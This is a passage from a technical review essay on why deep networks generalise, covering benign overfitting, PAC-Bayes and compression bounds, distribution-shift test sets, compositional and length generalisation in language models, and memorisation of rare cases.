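Suppose there are 100 training cases, one of which has the wrong label. Each case has one strong feature $s$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ and equals the correct label. Each also has a million weak features, which are randomly $+0.00316$ or $-0.00316$ and are unrelated to the label. The squares of a case's weak features add up to $c = 10$.

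The matrix $XX^\top$ records how much each pair of cases overlaps. A case's weak features overlap with themselves by 10, but with those of another case by only about 0.01 in either direction, because the products nearly cancel. So $XX^\top$ is close to $ss^\top + cI$, and the weight on the strong feature comes out as

$$\hat\theta_{\text{strong}} \approx \frac{s^\top y}{n + c} = \frac{99 - 1}{100 + 10} \approx 0.891$$

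With every label correct it would be $100/110 \approx 0.909$. The wrong label therefore changes this part of the prediction by only 0.018.

The model still fits the wrong label exactly. If that case has $s = +1$ and the label $-1$, the strong feature contributes $+0.891$ and the weak features contribute $-1.891$. The weak features store corrections for individual cases, and these corrections hardly ever affect new cases. A new case has its own random pattern of weak features, which matches the stored patterns only by chance, so its weak features typically contribute about 0.002.

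Bartlett and colleagues' general condition uses the variances of the data along independent directions, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, and two measures of how many weak directions there are. If $T_k = \lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \dots$ is the total variance beyond the first $k$ directions, the measures are

$$r_k = \frac{T_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{T_k^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2 + \lambda_{k+2}^2 + \dots}$$

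Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a constant times $n$. This separates the strong directions from the weak ones. The harm from noise is then proportional, within constant factors, to

$$\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}$$

In the example, $k^* = 1$ and $R_1$ is a million, so the sum is $0.01 + 0.0001$. The total variance divided by the largest variance must also be small compared with $n$. Here that ratio is 11, and there are $n = 100$ cases.

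Any of three changes to the example would stop the overfitting from being benign. With only about 100 weak features, the model can barely fit the labels, $XX^\top$ is nearly singular, and the weights become very large, as at the peak of double descent. With about as many strong features as training cases, each strong weight has too few cases to average out the noise. If the weak features are too large in total, with $c = 1{,}000$, the strong weight drops to $98/1{,}100 \approx 0.089$. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the signal "bleeding" into the other features. The model still gets the sign of most new labels right, but its numerical predictions are little better than always answering zero.

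The choice among exact fits matters too. Muthukumar and colleagues show that methods which put weight on as few features as possible tend to overfit noise, because they concentrate the noise in a few features instead of spreading it across many. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that, for such methods, the harm from fitting noise can also depend on whether the data follow a normal distribution. A fit that was harmless on the original data can also do harm on data from a new source. If the weak features were 100 times larger there, their typical contribution would rise from 0.002 to about 0.2.

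Overfitting in real networks seems to do some harm. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, test error rose steadily as the share of random labels grew. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) places much practical overfitting between benign and harmful, though closer to benign. It describes double descent as about 95% understood, but lists a general account of when overfitting is harmful, beyond least squares, as an unsolved challenge.

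### Where a preference for simple functions could come from

The smallest-norm rule is an example of a bias towards simple functions. In a deep network, such a bias could come from the architecture, gradient descent, or both.

Infinite Faculty's *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues showing that randomly chosen parameters are exponentially more likely to produce a simple function than a complex one. One of their test cases was a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, which have 128 combinations and so allow $2^{128}$ possible functions. Random parameters often produced very simple functions, such as the one that always answers "yes", which would practically never appear if every function were equally likely.

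A network with this bias might generalise even if training had no preference of its own. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, analysed a learner that picks weights at random from all those that fit the data. If a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can compute the right function, and the learner uses a large network of width $W$ and depth $D$, its error rate is at most of the order of

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

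ignoring constants and logarithms. The small network fits inside the large one in a vast number of ways, since the spare units can vary without much effect on the output. Good solutions therefore occupy far more of the parameter space than bad ones. With $w = 10$, $d = 3$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, the numerator is 300,000, whereas the large network has about nine million weights.

Madhow and Wang's guarantee still holds when some labels are wrong, but it weakens quickly. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of labels is wrong, the error bound is of order $W\epsilon$, so at width 1,000 it is uninformative once more than one label in 1,000 is wrong. Image networks do much better in practice. The result also assumes that a small network can compute the right function, which is hard to verify for photographs or text.

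Gradient descent adds a bias through the order in which it learns. In the regression example, it reduces each part of the error at a rate proportional to the corresponding eigenvalue of $XX^\top$. That eigenvalue is about 110 for the pattern all the cases share and about 10 for the parts peculiar to single cases. When the shared part of the error has fallen to 1% of its starting value, about 66% of the individual part remains. This matches Arpit and colleagues' finding that networks learn common patterns before they fit random labels, and explains why stopping early can help.

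Saxe and colleagues, whose work Infinite Faculty summarises, extended this idea to networks with several possible routes to an answer. The route that the network learns fastest tends to dominate, and it learns routes that serve many cases or tasks faster because more of the training data strengthens them. On this account, networks often generalise because a general solution is trained on more examples than each separate one. This advantage should be weakest for patterns that few training cases share.

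Researchers have not settled how much each source of bias matters. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites experiments in which researchers drew random weights until some fitted the data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent, which shows that gradient descent's own bias is not always necessary for good generalisation. But random search is feasible only for very small training sets, so these experiments cannot show how much that bias matters in large networks.

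A bias towards simplicity helps only when the simple pattern is the one that people want the network to learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) joined pictures of a handwritten 0 or 1 to photographs of cars or trucks. Every 0 went with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to give the answer. The trained networks relied on the digit alone. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the digits among the test pictures, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, although the vehicles were unchanged. An ordinary held-out test would have missed this reliance on the digit, because its digits and vehicles match too.

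### Bounds for the solution that training finds

Classical bounds on generalisation error get looser as the number of functions a network could compute grows. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds depend instead on the function the network learned, so they can be informative even for a network that can fit random labels.

The derivation starts with a single function $h$, chosen before anyone sees the data. The chance that its true error rate exceeds its training error rate by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. To cover many functions at once, we give each one a prior weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow it a share $\delta P(h)$ of the total failure probability $\delta$. Setting $e^{-2nt^2} = \delta P(h)$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function satisfies

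$$R[h] \le R_S[h] + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Functions with a high prior weight get tight guarantees, and adding functions to the class does not loosen these guarantees as long as the original functions keep the same weights. If a function takes $C$ bits to store and we give it a prior weight of about $2^{-C}$, then $\log(1/P(h))$ is about $0.69\,C$. The resulting compression bound implies that a network that fits the training data and compresses to a small file must do well on new cases from the same source.

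The small Inception network has 1.65 million parameters, which take up about 6.6 megabytes at 32 bits each. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training cases, the network must be compressed to a file of about 18 kilobytes for the bound to fall below 100%.

PAC-Bayes bounds save bits by covering a range of networks instead of one. They replace $\log(1/P(h))$ with the divergence between the prior $P$ and a distribution $Q$ over networks. If a network works equally well after small random changes to its weights, we can make $Q$ wide, which saves the bits needed to specify each weight precisely.

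Dziugaite and Roy used this in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017). They trained networks to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, then added random noise to the weights and adjusted the weights and the amount of noise to minimise the bound. For one network with about 470,000 parameters, the bound guaranteed an error rate below about 16%, and the noisy network's measured error was about 3%. For random labels the bound was above 100%, so this measure distinguishes true labels from random ones, as Zhang and colleagues' test requires.

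In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues bounded the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6%, which Wilson cites as surprisingly tight. They got this figure by using part of the training data to choose the prior. With a prior fixed in advance, their bound was about 58%, which better indicates how much of the network's success compression alone can explain.

Nagarajan and Kolter raised a general objection to a different family of bounds in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019). Uniform convergence bounds limit the largest gap between training and test error over a whole set of functions. The paper showed that such a bound can be too loose to be useful even when the set includes only the functions that training finds. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network to tell which of two nested high-dimensional spheres a point lay on, and its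 test error was low. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label accordingly. The moved points were as typical a sample as the originals, but the network got nearly all of them wrong. A bound that covers every typical sample and every function that training finds must cover this network on the moved points, so it cannot fall far below 100%.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (*In defense of uniform convergence*, 2020) replied that one can apply uniform convergence to a related, better-behaved network and then measure how much the trained network differs from it. Dziugaite and Roy's bound has a similar limitation, since it covers a noisy version of the trained network. How well such results explain the trained network depends on how similar it is to the network they cover.

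In 2023, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* gave bounds for language models. Lotfi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters by adjusting a much smaller set of numbers, so that the result compressed well. They guaranteed an average loss of at most about 12.1 bits per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with 15.6 for uniform guessing, and an error rate of at most about 96% in predicting the next token. These guarantees are better than chance, but an ordinary GPT-2 model of that size has a loss below five bits, so they account for only a small part of what it learned. According to Wilson, later work gives non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of parameters.

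It is unclear whether such bounds explain the benefit of larger models. Infinite Faculty notes that one recent compression paper's bounds favour models with fewer parameters, although larger models generalise better in practice. Wilson cites other bounds that become tighter as models grow, because larger trained models can compress to fewer bits. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a related 2025 bound for models that learn many tasks. This bound depends on how few bits can encode all the task solutions together, so structure shared between tasks tightens it regardless of parameter count. All these bounds apply only to new cases from the same source as the training data, so they do not limit errors on, for example, the shuffled digits and vehicles.

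### Comparing the measures

A bound that is too loose to guarantee much can still rank networks correctly by how well they generalise. Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, varying settings such as width, depth, learning rate and weight decay, and calculated more than 40 proposed measures for each. For each measure, they counted how often the one of two networks with the higher value also had the larger generalisation gap. They also changed one setting at a time, because a measure might succeed overall just by tracking a single influential setting such as depth.

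Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and some ranked networks in the wrong order. Measures of sharpness did best. These record how much a network's training loss rises when its weights change slightly, and they are closely related to PAC-Bayes bounds. This gives some support to the idea that good solutions don't need precise weights.

However, this success was not reliable. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) tested each measure under the least favourable change of settings instead of on average. By that standard, no measure did better than chance. A sharpness measure may therefore help to compare similar networks, but it cannot replace a held-out test.

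### Whether a mystery remains

Wilson argues that theorists had the tools to explain all this decades ago, and concludes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Wilson says a good learner can represent almost any function but has a "soft inductive bias" towards simple ones. A polynomial with powers up to 150 behaves this way if the coefficients of higher powers are penalised more. It fits simple data with a simple curve, yet it can fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical model with a similar preference for smooth functions, fits CIFAR-10 with partly random labels and still generalises reasonably well, as Zhang and colleagues' networks did.

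Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds, which rest on old mathematics, do separate learning from memorising. This convincingly answers the claim that no known measure of complexity could. But we can only find out how well a network compresses after training it, so the bounds explain why a compressible network generalises but not why training produced one. Wilson accepts part of this, and calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions.

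Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) emphasise that gap in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They agree that networks have a bias towards simple functions that generalise well, but say theorists still have to work out how it arises during training. Cheng and Spiegel, writing in November 2026, likewise consider double descent "not well understood in full generality", even though theorists can derive it for linear models. The two sides disagree more about how much an explanation should cover than about the facts.

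Simon and colleagues expect the missing part to depend on the structure of natural data as well as on networks, because no single method can generalise on completely arbitrary data. Current theory covers little of that structure. Researchers can show that a network will do well if its data have a simple enough explanation, but they usually cannot tell in advance whether the data have one.

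## From 2018: tests on shifted data, new combinations and longer problems

Held-out tests, and the bounds theorists prove for them, cover only new cases from the training source. Around 2018, researchers began to test networks more systematically on other cases, such as freshly collected photographs, unseen game levels, new combinations of familiar words and longer problems. These tests can measure generalisation beyond the training source, but their results are harder to interpret. A network may score low only because the new cases are harder, or high because they were not really new.

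### Rebuilt test sets

By 2018, researchers had compared image networks on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test photographs for almost ten years. They repeatedly kept whatever scored best, so they might have selected networks that suited those particular photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new CIFAR-10 test set for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), and accuracy on it was 4 to 10 percentage points lower for a broad range of networks.

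A year later, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did the same for ImageNet. They took new photographs from the original sources (the Tiny Images collection for CIFAR-10 and Flickr for ImageNet) and repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models they tested.

| Data and model | Old test set | New test set | Drop |
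|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

Chance cannot explain the ImageNet drops, because 10,000 test photographs are enough to measure accuracy to within about one point. If the cause were overuse of the old test sets, later networks should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old ones, since researchers had chosen them after more rounds of testing. In fact they gained more. In per cent, the results lay close to these lines:

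$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 72.7 \ \text{(CIFAR-10)}, \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2 \ \text{(ImageNet)}$$

The ranking of the networks also hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that overuse was an unlikely cause, though they could not rule out that it had raised every network's score by about the same amount.

They suspected the choice of photographs instead. For ImageNet, paid workers look at a grid of candidates and select those that show a given class. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it. Recht and colleagues built three new test sets of correctly labelled photographs from the same pool of candidates. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set that matched the old test set's selection frequencies as closely as possible, and by 3.2 points on the set that required a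 frequency of at least 0.7. It rose by 2.1 points on the set of the most frequently selected photographs.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. With only about ten workers per photograph, selection frequency is a noisy estimate, so a hard photograph can score well by luck. Matching on this score therefore let in harder photographs than intended. After they corrected for this, only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

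Most of the ImageNet drop thus seems to come from harder photographs. This does not rule out a weakness in the networks. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people did about equally well on the old and new photographs that were hardest for the networks.

### Accuracy on the line

A simple model shows how a harder test set could produce such lines. Suppose the difficulty $\tau$ of photographs follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a network with skill $s$ gets a photograph right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the photographs gives

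$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

If we apply $\Phi^{-1}$ to every accuracy, the transformed accuracies on the new photographs are a linear function of those on the old ones. For example, suppose the new photographs are harder by an amount that lowers every transformed accuracy by 0.4. A network at 90% then falls to 81%, while one at 60% falls to 44%. Weak networks lose more points than strong ones even without any overfitting. Recht and colleagues offer this as a plausible but unestablished explanation.

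The pattern turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on held-out data with their accuracy on shifted data. On the transformed scale, a straight line explained at least 99% of the variation for several CIFAR-10 shifts, and 98% for satellite pictures from later years. Changing the network size, training time or amount of training data moved a model along the line but not off it. Existing theory allows much more scatter, because it only limits the gap between the two accuracies to a measure of the distance between the two data sources.

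Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a picture by looking up the most similar stored ones, followed the same CIFAR-10 line as deep networks. The line therefore predicts how well a model will do after a shift, but a high position on it doesn't show that the model has learned something general rather than working by recall.

For some shifts, no line usefully relates accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues tested networks on images of breast tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data. Networks that were 95% accurate on images from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new hospital's images, so the held-out test was almost no help in choosing among them.

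### Sketches that were not new

Other test sets contain sketches, paintings and cartoons of the objects in ImageNet, whose training images are nearly all photographs. Networks trained on ImageNet do badly on these test sets. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web, did far better. The web contains many sketches, so CLIP may have seen similar images in training, but many researchers took its results as a sign that it could generalise to new styles.

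Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether close copies explained the result. LAION-400M, a public collection of web pictures, contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. The researchers removed 8.3 million training pictures that were closer to some test sketch than any ImageNet training picture was, and trained CLIP again. Accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14%, so close copies could not be the main reason for CLIP's success.

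Their method removed a sketch of a dog if the test contained a similar one, but left sketches of many other things. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that at least 11 million drawings and other renditions had survived a similar removal (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, and used them to extract 57 million pictures that were almost certainly photographs.

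CLIP trained on these photographs got 17.8% of renditions right, compared with 39.6% for CLIP trained on a random sample of the same size that included renditions. The photograph-only model was slightly better on test photographs, at 39.7% against 37.0%, so it was not a worse model overall. Replacing 13 million of its photographs with renditions raised its accuracy on renditions to 40.8%. As the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million pictures, the relative loss from leaving out renditions stayed about the same.

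The two experiments are compatible, because the earlier one removed particular sketches and the later one removed a style. A test that was a support shift for an ImageNet network was at most a density shift for CLIP. The model trained only on photographs still did much better than chance among hundreds of classes, so it had learned something that carries over to drawings. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

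### Generated game levels

Games avoid the problem of unknown training data, because a program can generate as many levels as the tester wants. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, researchers had often trained and tested agents on the same levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced the game CoinRun to separate training levels from test levels. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A number called a seed determines each level, so the tester knows which levels the agent has seen.

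Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels and tested them on unseen ones. The gap between training and test success was large below about 4,000 levels and still visible at 16,000. Only an agent with an unlimited supply of levels avoided overfitting to a training set, because it almost never met the same level twice. Later work on CoinRun, such as *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), uses such an agent as the standard to aim for.

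The amount of repetition makes the overfitting less surprising. In the 2020 experiments, agents trained on 500 levels for 256 million frames, or 512,000 frames per level. Since a level ends after at most 1,000 steps, the agents played each one at least about 500 times. With 16,000 levels and the same amount of training, they could have played each as few as 16 times.

Cobbe and colleagues then built Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The generator varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. Agents overfitted small sets of levels in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Researchers usually train agents on the first 200 levels and test them on levels from the full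 range, as in *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

These curves are the clearest evidence that variety in training can stop an agent from memorising. They do not show how the agent behaves on levels the generator could not produce, because the same generator made the training and test levels. An agent can even pass the CoinRun test after learning the wrong goal, such as reaching the far right of the level, because the coin is always there.

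### New combinations of familiar words

A person who learns a new verb can immediately use it in sentences they have never heard. *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, tested whether neural networks can do the same. Their dataset, SCAN, pairs simple commands with sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice" is paired with JUMP JUMP. They split the data into training and test sets in three ways, and trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time, on each training set.

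| Division | Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 80% | The rest | 99.8% |
| Length | Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" alone, and commands without it | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

The networks had seen "walk twice" and "run twice" and could carry out "jump", but they could almost never carry out "jump twice". Testing on the random split would not have revealed this failure.

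*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that the networks pick up biases that really exist in the training data. In the training examples for the "jump" division, "jump" never occurs next to another word, so a rule that treats it differently from "walk" fits every example. A rule that treats all verbs alike fits them too, as with plus and quus, and people prefer that rule. The paper builds this preference into a network by processing a word's meaning separately from its role in the sentence, and this network does substantially better than other recurrent networks.

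It is less certain how much we can learn from SCAN about generalisation more broadly. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not always test the intended ability, and that models which do well on it can do badly at the reverse task of turning actions into commands. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) split the data so that every word in the test commands was familiar and only the combination was new, as in "jump around right", and found more generalisation but still no reliable rule. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but their errors were not systematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules either.

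Large language models changed results on SCAN more than new architectures did. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues gave 14 worked examples to a version of GPT-3 trained on code. The examples showed how to split a command into shorter ones and translate those in turn. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports at least 99% accuracy with this method on every division of SCAN, including length. Accuracy was about 16% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its steps without first splitting the problem. SCAN had been public for years and may have been in the training data, but that cannot explain the difference, because both methods used the same model. The examples supplied the method of splitting, so the model did not have to discover it.

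### Problems with many steps

*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, tested language models on problems whose steps depend on earlier results. They represented each problem as a graph whose nodes are intermediate results, so they could make the problem larger without changing the rule. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It did very well on new problems of the same sizes as those in its training data, but failed on larger ones.

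They found that models were more likely to be right when whole fragments of the required calculation had appeared in training. They argued from this that the models match and join pieces of known solutions, without a general procedure for the whole calculation.

Small errors could also produce part of the decline. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the answer, it solves only about 37% of problems with 100 steps. A model could have the right procedure but fail on long problems because it carries out the steps unreliably. This calculation assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. Later models check their own work and can write a program to do the multiplication, so the GPT-4 scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

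### Measuring distance from the training data

Voigt and colleagues listed every valid program in their small arithmetic language, about 7 million, so they could measure how far each test problem lay from the training data. The programs combine an input $x$ with the four basic operations and functions such as sine and square root. A transformer receives 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden program and must write a program that computes the same function.

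To measure distance in behaviour, they run each program on a fixed grid of inputs and rescale its outputs to have mean zero and standard deviation one. They then compress each program's outputs to 32 numbers and take the straight-line distance between these lists. By this measure, $x$ and $x + x$ are identical, because rescaling removes the factor of two. To measure distance in structure, where $x$ and $x + x$ differ, they break each program's syntax tree into small fragments, count them and compress the counts to 32 numbers.

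The tests of density shift used three training sets of a million programs each. One had programs spread evenly over structures, another had them spread evenly over behaviours, and a "diverse" set was sampled evenly over distinct functions. All three could in principle contain any program. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved on its first attempt.

| Training set | Test: diverse | Test: even over behaviour | Test: even over structure |
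|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| Even over behaviour | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Even over structure | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |

The behaviour-trained model had the best single score but lost about two thirds of it when only the frequencies changed. The model with diverse training lost almost none of its score.

The effect of support shift depended on how the training region was defined. Models trained on programs near the centre of the behaviour space solved 13.1% of new problems both inside and outside that region. When the boundary was based on program structure, the success rate fell from 18.8% inside to 13.0% outside, a relative loss of about 30%. This loss may reflect difficulty as well as novelty, because programs with unusual structures could be harder for any model to write. The worst density shift reduced performance more than either support shift.

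Voigt and colleagues found that, on shifted tests, the problems a model solved were on average closer to its training programs than those it failed. They describe this as fuzzy retrieval. The evidence fits that description but does not establish it, since a model with a general but imperfect method could also do better on problems similar to its training programs. Larger models did better in every setting, but each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power by about the same factor, and the gap between familiar and new structures did not close.

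### Adding longer numbers

For addition, distance can be measured more simply, by the number of digits. Barman and colleagues trained language models on sums up to a fixed length and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. In the table, "plain" models read and write numbers as ordinary text. The other two versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, received extra help with numbers.

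| Model and longest training numbers | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, plain, 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain, 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B, plain, 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain, 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, numerical features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, digit positions | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

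The last version receives a label for each digit's place in its number, which makes it easier to line up units with units and tens with tens. The labels do not include a procedure for carrying, but they raised accuracy on the longest sums from zero to 34%. Much of the plain model's failure therefore came from losing track of positions. The result does not show whether the remaining errors have the same cause.

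Barman and colleagues tested a plain Llama model with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a quantity from a network's internal values. The probe predicted the last digits of the two numbers being added with 87% and 98% accuracy, but the last digit of their sum with only 13%, barely above guessing. Extra numerical training raised this to 85%. The model still failed on longer numbers, so having the right information about short sums did not give it a method for adding longer numbers.

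In another test, larger models received an explicit recursive rule for addition, which adds the last digits, passes on the carry and repeats. From 5 to 35 digits, accuracy fell from 90% to 39% for Qwen3-32B, and from 82% to 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. If the only problem were a constant error rate per step, the 5-digit scores would imply about 48% and 25% at 35 digits. Qwen's decline is fairly close to that, and roughly what one would expect from a model that applies the right rule unreliably, but Llama's is much steeper.

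However, even Qwen's correct answers are weak evidence that it followed the rule. At five digits, only 24 of its 90 correct sums came with a correct record of the steps. For the other 66, it must have reached the sum in some other way or recorded its steps wrongly.

They also tested finding a method separately from carrying it out. They asked models for a general formula for each school word problem, then asked them to apply their own formula to new numbers. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of 214 problems. It applied 181 of these correctly to ordinary numbers, but only 90 to much larger numbers. When it failed on the larger numbers, its formula was still right, so the model had generalised further than its final answers suggest.

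### Separate contexts for subtasks

Writing out intermediate steps makes long problems easier, but it also gives a model more irrelevant text to rely on. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, compared two ways of working through nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), with every result taken modulo 10. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model writes all the steps in one growing text and can see all of it. A recursive model opens an empty context for each subtask, solves it and passes only the answer back. Both used the same six-layer transformer and were trained on the same expressions.

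Both were nearly perfect on new expressions of lengths seen in training. The table gives their accuracy on problems whose full working was longer than any in training.

| Length of working, relative to the training limit | Separate contexts | One chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

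To find out what the chain-of-thought models had learned instead, Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one training set, an intermediate value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer. When they broke this link in the test, the chain-of-thought model was right only 7.0% of the time and gave the intermediate value 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to that value when it produced the final answer, was right 87.3% of the time. Across six such shortcuts, the chain-of-thought models scored at most 14.7%, and the recursive models at least 86.0%.

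The explanation uses description length, the number of bits needed to specify a rule. A chain-of-thought model can imitate the recursive one with little extra description length, so the usual guarantees for new cases from the same source are almost as good for both. But if a rule that uses the whole text is shorter than the shortest rule that uses only the current subtask, a learner that prefers short rules will choose one that uses the whole text. The chosen rule must depend on the text around the subtask. Otherwise, it would also work on the subtask alone, and it would be shorter than the shortest rule that does. It therefore gives a wrong answer to at least one subtask from its own training set when that subtask appears by itself.

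Because the recursive model handles each subtask in a separate context, a problem five times longer than any in training may consist entirely of subtasks it has practised, which removes much of the shift. Its accuracy fell in the longest group, where some of the individual contexts were themselves longer than those in training. The method also depends on training data that already divide each problem correctly, and it is not guaranteed to work on new kinds of subtask.

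### Whether frontier systems fail in the same way

The controlled experiments used models far smaller than current frontier systems. Voigt and colleagues' networks had at most eight layers and answered without intermediate reasoning. Barman and colleagues' largest model had 70 billion parameters. In a network with 0.6 billion parameters, trained to add in one format, accuracy collapsed just past 20 digits, but this is very weak evidence about a system that can run a calculator.

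Later systems have overcome some of these failures. The failure on SCAN persisted through several changes of architecture, until a language model given 14 worked examples succeeded. It did so by splitting the problem, which also helped Yang and colleagues' small models. They note that current systems widely use separate contexts, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publish guidance on doing so. The harness (the software around a model) can let such a system generalise further than the network would by itself.

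Success at larger scale is ambiguous, though. Voigt and colleagues argue that when a model trains on much of the internet, its training data will contain something similar to almost any benchmark problem. The experiments with CLIP support this for images, since the same network with the same amount of data did more than twice as well on drawings when its training set included drawings. A frontier model may therefore pass an old test of generalisation because its training data now includes similar problems, and its ability to go beyond that data may have improved much less.

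The shortcut argument also applies at any size, since it requires only a preference for short rules and training data in which a shortcut works. Larger and more varied data should make such shortcuts rarer, because a rule that relies on an accidental link has more chances to fail in training. Voigt and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since diverse training gave the steadiest scores. I therefore expect frontier systems to keep this weakness mainly where the accidental link seldom fails even in a very large training set.

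A direct test would be to withhold one kind of problem from a frontier model's training data, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with drawings, and then measure how well the model solves problems of that kind.

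## From 2019: memorising rare cases can improve accuracy

Benign overfitting explains why memorising odd cases may do little harm, but not why a network should memorise them. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman argued that when data contain many rare kinds of case, a learner has to memorise some training cases to be as accurate as possible.

### One example of a rare kind

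The class "bird" includes common kinds of picture, such as a sparrow on a branch, and rare ones, such as a penguin seen from behind. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of such kinds, and assumes that a learner often cannot label a kind reliably until it has trained on at least one example of that kind. The data have a long tail if the rare kinds together make up a substantial share of cases.

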